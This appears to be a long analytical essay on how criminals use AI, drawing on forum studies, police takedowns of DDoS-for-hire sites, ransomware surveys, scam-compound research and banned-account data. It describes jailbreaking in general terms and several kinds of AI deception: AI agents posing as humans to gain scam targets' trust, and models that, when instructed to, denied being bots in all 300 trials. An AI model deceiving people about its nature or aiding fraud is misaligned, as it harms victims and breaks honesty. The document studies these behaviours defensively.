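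Some of the lesser-known services did work. DarkGPT and EscapeGPT wrote malicious code that ran and that VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus programs, failed to flag. Trained researchers got these results with 2023 models, which were far weaker than current ones. The researchers knew what to ask for and could tell whether the answers were any good.

### What the forum study did

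Hughes and colleagues studied what criminals did with such tools using CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. A search for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "prompt" returned 808,526 threads, of which 97,895 began between 1 November 2022 and 10 December 2025.

There were too many threads to read them all, so the researchers read 3,203 closely. They chose 300 at random and another 300 by topic. A small open-weight model selected the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about *vibe coding*, which means describing a program to an AI in plain words and letting it write the code. One researcher also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

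The total of 97,895 threads is a little misleading, because the search words included "model" and "AI" and a single matching post brought in a whole thread. The classifying model marked only 2.7% of the threads as being about AI-assisted coding, and about a fifth of those were irrelevant, which leaves roughly 2,100 threads on the subject in three years. The study is still much larger than the one earlier analysis of forum discussions it describes, which covered 160 threads.

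### Novices, skilled users and ready-made scripts

Forum users talked a lot about criminal chatbots but rarely reported using them. Sellers advertised them on most of the big forums until late 2024. Users asked for free access, speculated about the future of hacking and posted screenshots of a chatbot discussing crime in general terms. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that the chatbots had helped beginners learn to carry out attacks or build a working tool. When one much-publicised service closed, its apparent developers wrote that it was just ChatGPT without restrictions and that the press had exaggerated it.

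Beginners who tried ordinary chatbots for coding also made little progress. They couldn't tell which part of a program was broken, so they couldn't ask for the right fix. Several users said you need to know roughly how code works before AI can help you write it. Meanwhile, ready-made scripts were easy to get, and they worked. When a beginner posted his AI-assisted attempt at hiding malware, a more experienced member mocked him, saying defenders would be delighted if this was the future.

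Skilled users benefited more, but only modestly. One spent an hour trying ten scripts from the web that were supposed to download emails and list their subject lines, then asked ChatGPT, which wrote one that worked at the first attempt. Such users turned to the chatbot instead of searching for error messages and copying code from help sites. Much of the work they described was for their day jobs or hobbies. The researchers saw no credible account of anyone using AI to find a new software flaw, and no serious malware on sale with a language model built in.

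In RAND's small trial, by contrast, novices seemed to gain the most, but the two findings don't necessarily conflict. RAND gave its novices a task for the day and no kit. A forum beginner can use a free script instead of spending an evening trying to get help from a chatbot, so the chatbot may give him almost no uplift over the script.

People also go to forums for company. Hughes and colleagues stress that beginners want to belong to a group and to learn from people whose respect they care about. Several members complained bitterly about AI-written posts, one of them because he could talk to a chatbot elsewhere if he wanted to. AI tutors may therefore draw fewer people into cybercrime than policymakers fear, at least among those who come for the social life.

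By contrast, in August 2025 Anthropic described a ransomware seller who depended on AI to make his product. If one unskilled person can do that, his customers don't need AI, and a single safeguard failure supplies them all. This is one case, and the forum researchers saw few signs of others like it. But a few sellers can supply a whole market, so a study of typical forum members could easily miss the people who matter most.

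### Small schemes and scams

Forum members did find uses for AI, mostly in schemes that made small amounts of money many times over. They filled websites with AI-written articles to collect advertising income, ran many fake social media accounts, and generated e-books to sell. These schemes often earned a few hundred dollars a week and still took a lot of manual work, such as editing the text so that search engines wouldn't mark it as spam.

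These schemes quickly become less profitable. Once everybody can produce a hundred articles a day, each article earns less, so people produce more of them, which is the crowding that Florêncio and Herley described. Google's AI summaries reduced earnings further from 2024 on, because readers who got an answer at the top of the page no longer clicked through to the sites below.

Forum members who ran romance scams, or a related trade in which the scammer sells sexual chat while posing as somebody else, used AI to write to more people at once, make pictures of a person who doesn't exist and get fake profiles past identity checks. One said that answering messages in a cloned voice helped people trust him. Others reported that business was getting harder because potential victims had grown suspicious and some were choosing chatbots for romance instead. One member guessed that if 5,000 people copied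 a popular scheme for AI-generated influencers, 4,995 would fail. A few instead advertised that a real woman was answering, and charged more.

The forums contained little first-hand evidence of AI fraud against companies. Members mainly shared news stories about it, and the researchers suspect that more professional groups commit this fraud out of sight.

### Whether the guardrails did it

Hughes and colleagues describe themselves as critics of the AI industry, so their conclusion about its safeguards carries some weight. They report that forum members had early success getting around the restrictions on mainstream chatbots, but grew frustrated from late 2024 on because working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a week or less. Many then turned to open-weight models, where an old jailbreak keeps working, but those models were worse and slower and needed expensive hardware. Members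 also reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, refused less than the American ones.

The researchers conclude that safeguards added enough cost and inconvenience to keep people from building anything large on these models, even though individuals could get past the safeguards. A spammer who needs ten thousand AI-written messages every day can't rely on a workaround that will stop working within days. The researchers also write that such measures "cannot deter motivated attackers". The University of Edinburgh's press summary, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, makes a stronger claim, crediting guardrails with "significant effects in reducing harm".

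The same study found that novices got nothing useful out of unrestricted chatbots, which casts doubt on whether the restrictions on other chatbots are what holds beginners back. The unrestricted models may simply have been poor, and a leading model without safeguards would have helped more. In that case, the protection depends on the gap in capability between guarded and open models. Or most members may never have wanted AI for hacking because scripts were enough, in which case the safeguards deserve little credit for the calm. Complaints about short-lived jailbreaks are good evidence that safeguards cause friction, but they can't show what people would have done without it.

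The case is clearer for images. In 2023 one forum member offered to make fake nude pictures of any woman, at a dollar for one and 75 dollars for 90. Buyers were paying for something that a mainstream image generator would have refused to make. In early 2026 the image generator of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, produced sexualised pictures of real people for ordinary users, who no longer had to pay a specialist. This led to calls for a ban on the platform. Hughes and colleagues suggest that researchers could follow the prices of such services to see how well safeguards work. The price is a rough measure of $s$ for somebody who pays another person to get around the safeguards, because competition and cheaper computing also push prices down.

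### When the tool disappears

The argument that an imperfect barrier can still limit crime appeared earlier in research on *booters*, websites that carry out denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks for a fee. These attacks make a website or home connection unusable by flooding it with traffic from many machines. Collier and Thomas, who co-wrote the forum study, had studied booters for years. A subscription starts at a few dollars a month and costs about 20 dollars for unlimited use. The customers are the clearest example of low-skilled kit users, and many are teenagers who want to cut off an opponent in an online game or disrupt a school exam. Many also wrongly believe that using a booter is legal.

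In December 2018 the FBI seized the web addresses of 15 booters (DDoS-for-hire sites). One of them had a spare address, registered that June and never used. According to *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), the site at that address was among the million most visited in the world three days after the seizure. Attacks fell for a few weeks and then recovered.

Police in several countries tried again on a larger scale four years later. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measures the effects. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 addresses belonging to the 48 largest booters, about half of those then working. In May 2023 the police seized 13 more. The researchers could observe the effects unusually well because they ran the warning page that visitors to the seized addresses were sent to.

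| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses seized | 49 | 13 |
| Booters that came back | Over half | All |
| Median time to return | One day | Two days |
| Fall in attacks worldwide | 20–40% | Very little |

The sellers reopened their sites almost at once, looking much like before, but with 80–90% fewer visitors. Attacks still recovered within about six weeks at most, probably because some customers moved to booters that the police hadn't touched, and a small number of heavy users followed their supplier to the reopened site and carried out most of the attacks. A study of forum posts after earlier police actions, which Vu and colleagues cite, found that some members said they had moved to other sites, while others said they had changed their habits or given up.

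A much cheaper measure had a longer effect. From December 2017 to June 2018, British police spent a few thousand pounds on Google adverts telling people in the UK who searched for booters that using one is a crime. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, though the effect disappeared soon after the adverts ended. In the later operation, the British police also set up fake booters and showed a warning to customers who registered. Vu and colleagues found that forum members talked about the risk more and that some operators left the business.

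The difference fits the three-way rule. Seizing one booter leaves $B$ almost unchanged, because an equally good one costs the same 20 dollars. Fear of the police lowers the value of every booter at once, so switching doesn't help. Account bans resemble the seizures in this respect. A ban with a credible threat of a police report would work more like the adverts, at least on a teenager who doesn't realise he is committing a crime. It would do little to stop someone running an open-weight model on their own computer.

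These findings may not fully apply to AI. Booters have almost no lawful users, so the police can close them completely, while nobody is going to close a general chatbot. Booter customers also want something trivial, and people with more at stake may not give up as easily.

### What changed in 2026

The forum researchers extended their sample to 10 July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads. About 77,000 of those came from the last seven months, so AI-related threads were appearing roughly four times as fast as before, unless the archive itself had grown faster. The researchers read 575 threads in this round.

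In January, forum members began using Claude for coding on a large scale, as did the software industry. They used it for the ordinary programming that any online business needs, and only rarely for anything specific to crime. They used AI agents mainly for tedious maintenance and for running bots. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of Claude. Members with some skill finished projects quickly but then complained that nobody would buy them.

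Jailbreaks grew more elaborate, which the researchers take as a sign that AI companies were getting better at blocking simple ones. Some sellers offered access to Claude that they didn't have. Prices for freelance programming fell, and many forum members worried about losing lawful work in IT. Skilled programmers with no income would be more dangerous recruits than novices with chatbots, and Hughes and colleagues think job losses may eventually have the largest effect if unemployed programmers turn to crime.

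Forum beginners were still struggling in July, even though a coding agent had solved RAND's challenges without expert help in a June retest. Part of the reason may be that new abilities take time to come into regular use. The tasks also differ, because a practice break-in ends when the agent reads out the flag, while a forum member who wants to sell a program has to keep it running for months. Members often complained about code they could no longer maintain. Refusals may have contributed too. The forums may also underrepresent successful attacks, since anyone who had used an agent to break into a company had good reason not to post about it.

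### What an open forum leaves out

The forums in the study are open to anyone who registers. Professional crews mostly talk in private or invitation-only groups, and state-backed groups don't discuss their work with strangers. The findings therefore apply to novices, kit users and the small-time sellers who serve them. Even some of these people have moved to Telegram, Discord and YouTube, and many forums are shrinking.

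Hughes and colleagues reply that news of a real breakthrough would leak out, because somebody would sell the tool or write a guide to it, as happened with earlier tools. They found hardly any such trade. This is a fair argument for the years when AI took skill to use, but it weakens as the models improve. When forum members in the study asked for bots that could browse web marketplaces, others told them to use the agents that AI companies already offered. Criminals don't need a black market for a capability that anyone can get with a monthly subscription, so the absence of one is only weak evidence that they aren't using it.

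### Growing numbers of adverts

Another count got more dramatic results. Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports on a talk by Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official who now works for Halcyon, which sells ransomware protection. Her team searched 77 Telegram channels, 20 dark web forums and five underground markets. Posts that mentioned AI crime tools rose from 38 in December to 1,486 in February, a 39-fold increase. Sellers offered free trials and several price levels, and Telegram bots took the orders.

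Halcyon's count of posts fits the forum study better than it first seems to. Both describe a burst of activity at the beginning of 2026, and Halcyon's search included Telegram channels, where much of the trade now happens. But a post may be an advert, a request for a free copy or an attempt to defraud other criminals, and the forum researchers saw a clear rise in fraudulent offers in the same months. The count also started at only 38, which makes any growth look enormous.

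Most of what Halcyon found on sale was stolen or jailbroken access to ordinary AI services, with stolen ChatGPT accounts starting at 10 cents. At that price, a ban costs an attacker almost nothing in money, though each replacement account has the same filters as the last one and may not live long. Kaiser expects companies to face more attacks from people with little ability, along with steady pressure from skilled groups.

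### Who counted the 84%

In October 2026, CBS News reported a much larger number in *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026). The number comes from the *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026) by Semperis, which sells protection for the systems that control employees' logins. Semperis surveyed 1,200 IT and security professionals, all of whom worked for organisations that had suffered at least one successful ransomware attack, according to Pogorelec's *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families* (2026).

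The counts therefore came from victims. A victim may notice that an email was unusually fluent or that a voice on the phone was fake, but usually can't tell whether the attacker used a chatbot to write the malware or translate the ransom note. Victims' answers are therefore partly guesses, made at a time when AI is widely discussed. Victims may also find it more comfortable to blame AI than an old flaw that nobody had fixed.

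The term "linked" is even looser. Semperis says that 84% of attacks "weaponized AI in some way". It also reports that 40% of respondents had suffered an AI-based attack and that 44% said the attackers had exploited their own company's AI systems. These two figures add up to 84, which may be a coincidence. But if the 84% is their sum, the victim's AI was the weak point in more than half of the "linked" attacks, and the attacker may not have used any AI. Refusals and account bans on a chatbot would not stop those attacks.

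It is also unclear whether the 84% refers to attacks or victims. Semperis writes of 84% of attacks, and CBS News of 84% of surveyed victims. The two figures can differ because 69% of the organisations had suffered several attacks in the past year. In a figure for victims, an organisation with one AI-assisted attack out of five would count the same as one where all five were AI-assisted.

Proofpoint, another vendor, sells email security. In its *2026 AI-Era Ransomware Report* (2026), 65% of ransomware victims said that AI made the attack more effective. Palmer (2026) covered the report in the press that July, in *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness*. Depending on the question, then, AI played a part in 40%, 65% or 84% of cases. None of the three figures shows whether the attack would have failed without AI, which one would need to know to judge a safeguard.

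Semperis' own figures give some reason to doubt that AI has transformed the business. The share of victims who paid fell from 78% in 2024 to 69% in 2025 and 59% in 2026. Attackers may make up for that with more attacks or larger demands.

Investigators who examine break-ins have better evidence than the victims do, and they describe a less sweeping role for AI. *3AM Hits European Schools*, published by the security company Bitdefender on 3 November 2026, describes a ransomware attack in which a person ran some parts and an AI agent ran others. Baciu, a Bitdefender researcher, calls it the first such case the company has investigated. If agents had been carrying out most ransomware attacks, Bitdefender would surely have seen one sooner. AI help with writing leaves fewer traces, so it could be as common as the surveys suggest without showing up in such investigations.

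The incident-response firm S-RM also found that attackers used AI mainly for communication. DLA Piper's *Key takeaways from the S-RM Cyber Incident Insights Report 2026* (2026) describes ransomware groups that now work in more countries and write more convincing messages with AI's help. S-RM was more worried about companies that install AI agents without securing them than about fully autonomous attacks, which was also the forum study's conclusion. The firm also encountered inexperienced groups that broke in and stole data but then spoiled the negotiation by setting impossible deadlines or publishing the data too early.

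## Fraud tools: fake voices, fake faces and automated scam conversations

Investment scams consist mostly of conversation, which can go on for months, whereas a ransomware gang talks to its victim for a few days after the break-in. One of the costliest kinds of investment scam is *romance-baiting*, also known as pig butchering, in which a stranger befriends or courts somebody online, then persuades them to put their savings into a cryptocurrency site that the scammers control.

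### Who does what in a scam compound

Many of these scams come from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia where criminal companies keep hundreds of workers, many of whom traffickers lured with false job offers. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders, mostly trafficking survivors but also managers, money launderers and AI specialists. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff did the messaging.

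These workers send "wrong number" texts or open dating profiles, then ask about the target's job, city, family and investing experience. They drop anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to reply, and court the rest for weeks using scripts and an invented character. One survivor played a successful woman in the beauty industry, because most men wouldn't ask for details. Once the victim trusts the character, the worker has to pass them to a senior colleague, who gets the victim to invest, shows them false profits, often lets them withdraw a little, and finally demands invented fees until the victim's money runs out.

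The other 13% of the staff do this last stage, along with management, laundering and technical work. Much of the technical side is for sale. A survivor's team leader told him that a copy of a fake investment site, including the source code, cost a little over 200 dollars. Identity documents for registering a profile cost 70 to 100 dollars. Online marketplaces also offer face-altering software, lists of likely victims and laundering services. Labour is the main thing a compound has to supply for itself.

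Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, a trafficked worker from India, had four days to make each victim fall in love. According to the Associated Press's *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026), he typically chatted with more than 100 people a shift. Records he smuggled out list about 50,000 targets in at least 17 countries in one month. That is about 1,700 a day, so most targets can't have received much more than a greeting.

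### What AI does there now

From late 2024 onwards, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 of the insiders they interviewed about AI, and all 34 said that workers used ChatGPT every day. Workers pasted in a victim's messages to get a draft reply, translated it, or asked for a different tone, such as that of an upper-class professional. Managers forbade Chinese models because they feared that the Chinese government was watching, so the compounds had a reason to stay with American models that had safeguards. In Reuters' *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025), a former captive at KK Park, a large compound in Myanmar, said that many workers used the free version of ChatGPT.

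Some compounds also use software with the models built in. Di Girolamo (2026) examined two sets of these tools in *Deceptive by Design* for C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates security threats. KT Smart Translation covers more than 100 languages and has a GPT-4 role-play chatbot that workers can supply with facts about a profession. SCRM Champion shows conversations from 15 platforms on one screen, suggests replies and transfers victims from one worker to another. CloudSeven monitors workers' screens and writes reports on them for the overseers.

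None of this gives criminals a skill they couldn't already buy, but it saves labour, which most helps the groups that employ the most people. In a division of 300, about 260 people write messages. If AI lets each of them handle twice as many victims, the division gains the equivalent of 260 workers whom it doesn't have to house, feed or guard, while a lone scammer who doubles his output gains the equivalent of one.

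A fully automatic chatbot could change that, because a lone scammer could then run as many conversations as he could pay for. Gressel and colleagues had heard of no compound that had automated the whole courtship. Insiders said the main reason was cost, since trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model by the message. Cost will matter less as models get cheaper. For now, if every AI company cut a compound off, it would go back to having captive workers use scripts and ordinary translation software.

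### Testing a chatbot against a person

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether a model could gain a scam target's trust without human help. Twenty-two people, mostly from a university community, exchanged WhatsApp messages for a week with two partners they believed were human. One was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods, and the other was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o. The agent split its replies into short messages, added typos, waited a few minutes before answering and went offline at night. Both partners kept the conversation platonic. On the seventh day, each asked the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment site.

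The AI persuaded 46% of the participants (ten people) and the human persuaded 18% (four people). With so few participants, the gap could be due to chance. Each participant dealt with both the AI and the human, so how often chance would produce such a gap depends on how many people complied with both. If all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI, it would happen about 3% of the time. If none of them did, it would happen about 18% of the time. Participants also rated the AI higher on standard trust questionnaires, and that difference is much less likely to be due to chance (p = 0.007).

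The AI seems to have won by being more attentive. Participants sent it 70 to 80% of all their messages, and one called it "a very good listener". The contest was probably easier for the AI than a real one would be, because its human rivals lacked the months of practice that real scammers have and nobody was threatening them. Participants also had to chat for at least 15 minutes a day, so the trial didn't test whether the AI could get through the first days, when many real targets stop replying. The trial is decent evidence that models from early 2025 could keep up a friendly conversation for a week at least as well as a briefly trained person. It doesn't show that they could persuade someone to hand over their savings, since installing an app costs nothing, but the compounds don't give that task to their junior staff either.

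When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants picked the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. It may also mean that people can spot the signs of an AI once they are told to look, which would support using warnings.

### Faces and voices

Scammers need more than text when a victim asks for a video call. Haotian AI, a Chinese program that scammers use, changes the caller's face live on WhatsApp, Zoom or Teams. The reporter in 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’* tried it in 2026 and spoke to someone whose face it had replaced with his own. The fake face stayed convincing when that person pinched their cheek and covered their nose, and the program ran on a gaming laptop.

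Refusals by the large AI providers don't affect Haotian. The tool is probably built from open-source face-swapping software, according to the summary in beSpacific's *Inside the Chinese Realtime Deepfake Software Powering Scams Around the World*, and its customers are really paying for technical support. Its makers have earned more than $4 million. The firm Elliptic traced the payments and linked almost half of them to a scam marketplace under US sanctions, according to Briefly's *The Ultra-Realistic AI Face Swapping Platform Driving Romance Scams*. Closing Haotian would hurt its customers for a while, as closing a phishing kit does, but UN officials have identified more than ten such tools that criminals in the region may use, according to AI News' *The Ultra-Realistic AI Face Swapping Platform Driving Romance Scams* (2025).

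Face-swapping software doesn't make a caller charming, so scam compounds advertise for "AI models", real people with good social skills who appear on the calls behind the swapped face. Malwarebytes' *Scam compounds hiring “AI models” to seal the deal* describes a 24-year-old applicant who said they spoke four languages and asked for 7,000 dollars a month. Pay near that level would show that the software hasn't removed the need for a skilled person on the call.

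Voice cloning is different because it can give fraudsters an ability they lacked. Hired workers, however cheap, can't reproduce a particular grandson's voice. In a "distress scam", the victim gets a call in a relative's cloned voice about an accident or an arrest. The fraud may be over in an hour, so it doesn't need staff to court the victim for weeks. Voice cloning is therefore one of the few fraud tools that might help a lone novice more than a scam compound. Sellers on Huione, a Chinese-language marketplace for scammers, were advertising voice and face tools by 2025, according to Recorded Future's *How Huione Marketplace Is Reshaping Global Fraud*. Reported losses are still small, with Americans attributing a little over 5 million dollars to distress scams with AI in 2025.

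### What the loss figures can show

That number comes from the FBI's yearly count of internet crime complaints, which first listed AI separately in 2025. The table's figures come from PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* and the FBI's totals.

| Type of crime | Losses in complaints that mention AI | All reported losses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8.6 billion | 7% |
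| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3 billion | 1% |
| Tech and customer support | $19 million | $2.1 billion | 1% |
| Confidence and romance | $19 million | $929 million | 2% |
| All internet crime | $893 million | $20.9 billion | 4% |

The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related only if the victim mentions AI. The true share is probably far higher, particularly for romance scams, because victims have no way of knowing that a scammer was pasting replies from ChatGPT. The count may also include some scams that didn't use AI, since a victim who put money into a fake "AI trading" fund would mention AI too. Many victims never complain. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, estimates that Americans lost nearly 200 billion dollars to fraud in 2024, about ten times the losses people reported to the FBI in 2025.

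Chainalysis, a company that sells software for tracing cryptocurrency, used public blockchain records to identify scams that had sent money to Chinese sellers of face-swapping software and language models. In *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, Burns Koven (2026) told a US Senate committee that these scams took in an average of $3.2 million each, compared with $719,000 for scams without such payments.

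The 4.5-fold difference in profits is not a reliable measure of AI's effect, because large, well-organised operations buy more of everything. In the same testimony, scams that used phishing kits earned 688 times as much as regular scams, and scams that bought social media accounts in bulk earned 238 times as much. A kit costing a few hundred dollars can't plausibly multiply a criminal's income by 688, so most of that gap must come from who buys kits. The same is presumably true of AI to some extent. However, the comparison group includes scammers who used ChatGPT or paid for their tools by card, which makes AI's effect look smaller.

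The AI-linked scams had a median daily revenue of 4,838 dollars, against 518 for the others, and received an average of 35.1 transfers a day, against 3.89. Both figures are about nine times as high, so the money per transfer was nearly the same, at around 135 dollars. (Dividing a median by an average is crude, but the two ratios are very close.) Burns Koven suggests that AI makes scams both larger and more persuasive. These figures fit "larger" better, as one would expect if AI mainly adds labour.

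### Whether fraud wears itself out

Fraud may also limit itself. As a scam becomes well known, such as the stranger with a cryptocurrency tip, fewer people fall for it, and scammers competing for the same victims each get less. The small-time romance scammers on the forums Hughes and colleagues studied were already complaining about this.

Some FBI figures also suggest that the average victim is losing less. Complaints about cryptocurrency investment fraud rose by 48% in 2025 while losses rose by 25%, so the average loss fell by about 16%, from roughly 139,000 dollars to 117,000. But among people over 60, complaints about all kinds of internet crime rose by 37% and losses by 59%, so the average older victim lost more. According to Investment Executive, a Canadian trade newspaper, Chainalysis found that the average payment to a cryptocurrency scam rose from 782 dollars in 2024 to 2,764 in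 2025. Chainalysis counts payments worldwide and the FBI counts people who complain, so both can be right. These figures don't show a general fall in losses per victim.

Even if people's wariness reduced scammers' income, profits would rise if costs fell by more. Suppose a month of chatting with 100 people brings in 1,000 dollars and costs 600 in labour. If wariness cuts the income to 840 dollars and AI cuts the cost to 300, profit rises from 400 dollars to 540.

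Translation also lets scammers move on from a saturated market. Koorimannil's targets included a widowed tailor in Kurdistan and a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan, whom few scammers could have courted in their own languages five years earlier. Wariness also spreads slowly. Of the 3,780 cryptocurrency investment victims whom the FBI contacted in 2025, 78% did not know they were being scammed. Saturation is probably a real problem for a lone operator with one scheme and one language, but a scam compound can change its script, country or type of scam. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodian network that ran investment, romance, gambling and fake-police scams at the same time.

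### What an AI company can see

A filter that reads single messages has almost nothing to go on. Gressel and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations, which human experts checked in part, and ran them through three filters that companies offer to developers. Meta's Llama Guard 3 had caught 98% of invented tax scams, with their threats and deadlines. It flagged 2% of the romance-baiting chats, and every flag was a mistake. OpenAI's filter flagged 19%, also all by mistake, in one case because it read a tease about awkwardness as harassment. (OpenAI's and Google's filters missed the tax scams too. Their makers designed them to find abusive language, so they were never likely to do well.)

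The researchers also gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the agent's instructions, which told them to hide that they were AI, then asked five versions of "are you a bot?" twenty times each. None of the 300 answers disclosed that the model was AI. Companies could train models to disclose this, which would hamper fully automated scams but would not affect the usual arrangement today, in which a human worker reads the question and types the denial.

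A whole account can reveal more about a scam than a single request. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that advertised to Indonesian men who liked golf and yachts. A chatbot posed as a flirtatious receptionist, then human "mentors" took over and pressed for payments. The same people used ChatGPT to write daily reports on each victim, including a "kill" value, their estimate of how much more money they could extract. One user asked for tax advice and gave his occupation as "scammer". OpenAI banned the accounts and thinks the operation was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month, though that estimate is based on what the scammers themselves typed.

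OpenAI acknowledges in *Scam operations* (2025) that scam centres usually try to start again after a ban. Replacement accounts are easy to find. Besides the ten-cent ChatGPT accounts on Telegram, a seller on one hacking forum claimed in early 2025 to have 20 million ChatGPT accounts, according to GI-TOC, a network of researchers on organised crime. CloudSeven had more than 20 models and providers built in, so its users could switch supplier without changing their software.

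Di Girolamo recommends that AI companies check the identity of anyone who wants to connect software to their models. This looks better than banning individual workers, because one software seller serves many compounds and has more to lose. But CloudSeven's seller was probably HiSeven, a registered Singapore company with a public cooperation agreement with Alibaba Cloud. A company like that would pass an identity check, so AI companies would have to check what the software is for. HiSeven and its brands closed in December 2025 for reasons that remain unclear, and some web pages that had advertised them began redirecting visitors to another product.

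### Banks, networks and identity checks

Measures outside the model work the same way whether a person or a chatbot wrote the messages. An FBI team asks banks to freeze fraudulent transfers before the money moves on. In 2025 it handled 3,900 incidents involving $1.16 billion and froze 58% of the money. Much of cybercrime is limited by the difficulty of getting the money out, and a freeze blocks that step after scammers have already spent weeks on conversation.

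But somebody has to notice the fraud in time, and romance-baiting victims mostly don't, so the FBI contacts them itself. It estimates that its warnings saved 226 million dollars in 2025, or about 60,000 dollars for each person warned. That total is only around 3% of the 7.2 billion dollars that Americans reported losing to cryptocurrency investment fraud. Banks could intervene more often too, but Burns Koven points out that they hesitate to stop customers from spending their own money. She asks regulators to tell banks when they may step in.

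Cutting off the compounds' internet access has mostly led them to relocate. Starlink, the satellite internet service, disconnected 2,500 kits near compounds in late 2025, according to Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused* (2026). At least 25 new compounds have gone up in Myanmar since then, and at least 13 of them have used Starlink. Similarly, when Telegram removed some of Huione's accounts, vendors kept selling through other marketplaces. In May 2026 an American task force and several technology companies disrupted 1.4 million social media and email accounts in four days, but nobody has yet published how quickly the scammers replaced them.

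Such efforts are voluntary in the United States. Britain, the European Union, Australia and Singapore now require companies to do more against scams or face penalties. Sascha Meinrath, a telecommunications professor at Penn State, told the Associated Press that "the cost of facilitating scamming is zero" for American companies.

Scammers try to get past identity checks on social media and dating sites with bought documents and, increasingly, swapped faces. The checks can still be expensive for a scam compound, because the cost grows with the number of profiles. A worker like Koorimannil uses dozens. If 24 profiles each needed a bought identity at $85, equipping one worker would cost about $2,000, and equipping 260 workers would cost over half a million. The compound would have to pay again each time a platform found and closed the profiles.

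## Break-ins with AI agents, from unskilled operators to a state-backed group

Scam compounds use AI mainly for conversation, while people who break into company networks use it to write programs and, since 2025, to run whole stages of an attack through AI agents. Victims can rarely tell afterwards whether a person or an agent issued a command. AI companies often can, because the requests pass through their servers, so much of the evidence about agent-run break-ins comes from them.

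### What 832 banned accounts used Claude for

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, after its automated checks and investigators found them. It leaves out other accounts banned for hacking that year because they lacked enough detail to match the activity to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The data contain 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

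They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up three parts.

| Part | Maximum | What earns points |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | Clear intent to do harm, technical skill, known links to attackers, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 35 | How far the model can help with the harm requested, and use of a coding agent or programming interface, which can automate the work |
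| Impact | 30 | Scores from Anthropic's safety classifiers, and investigators' judgement of the actual or possible consequences |

The total is meant to measure how much AI helped someone towards harm. It doesn't measure damage, since an account can receive impact points for consequences that never happened.

Most of the banned users wanted help with preparation. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) used Claude to write malware, and about 65% used it to disguise files from security software. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for *lateral movement*, or moving from one machine to others inside a network. Those 54 had an average score of 56, compared with 47 for the whole group, and lateral movement distinguished the riskier accounts better than any other technique.

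Attackers may have preferred to do the later stages by hand, or most of them may never have got into a network and so had no use for help moving around one. The percentages are consistent with both explanations, but the second fits the forum beginners Hughes and colleagues studied.

The share of accounts with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Requests to search for user accounts on systems the attacker had already entered became 8.9% more common, and requests to automate data theft became 6.2% more common. Requests to build tools fell by 12%, and requests for help with phishing fell by 8.6%.

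Technical skill, which investigators usually treat as a sign of danger, was a poor one in this sample. Guru and colleagues took the skill grade out of the total score and found that it correlated with the rest at r = 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score (0.28 squared). The number of techniques an account used did no better, at r = 0.27.

### Who is missing from the sample

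The study covers only people whom Anthropic caught, so it leaves out skilled attackers who kept each request innocuous or ran an open-weight model. If the best attackers are also the best at hiding, the skilled people in the sample are the ones who made mistakes, and their scores may differ from those of skilled attackers who weren't caught.

Claude graded the users' skill from their prompts and tools, which is hard to do well when an agent does the work. An expert who has built good software around the model may type very little, and a beginner may look expert because the agent chose expert tools. Such errors weaken the measured correlation. If Claude's grades had a correlation of only 0.6 with true skill, the observed 0.28 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.47 (0.28 divided by 0.6), and skill would account for about 22% of the variation.

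Nobody scored attackers this way before AI agents, so we also can't tell whether the weak link between skill and risk is new.

The rise from 33% to 56% is less dramatic than it looks, because nearly all of it must come from accounts that crossed from low to medium. Verizon's 2026 annual report on data breaches used the first 11 months of the same data, covering 793 accounts, and fewer than 1% of them (at most seven) were rated high or critical, according to *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (jcmunera, 2026). If scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average increase of 6 points would be enough to produce the rise.

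Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed. Anthropic may have found serious users in the second half whom it would have missed in the first. Its classifiers also assign some of the impact points, so a more sensitive classifier can raise the score of a user whose behaviour hasn't changed. The shift towards work inside networks is harder to explain this way, though changes of 6 to 9% are small.

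Finally, these users had already received help by the time Anthropic banned them. Somebody who gave up after a first refusal would have left too little activity to classify, so the study can't show how many people the refusals stopped. Judging the bans would require knowing how long each account was in use before Anthropic closed it and what its owner did next.

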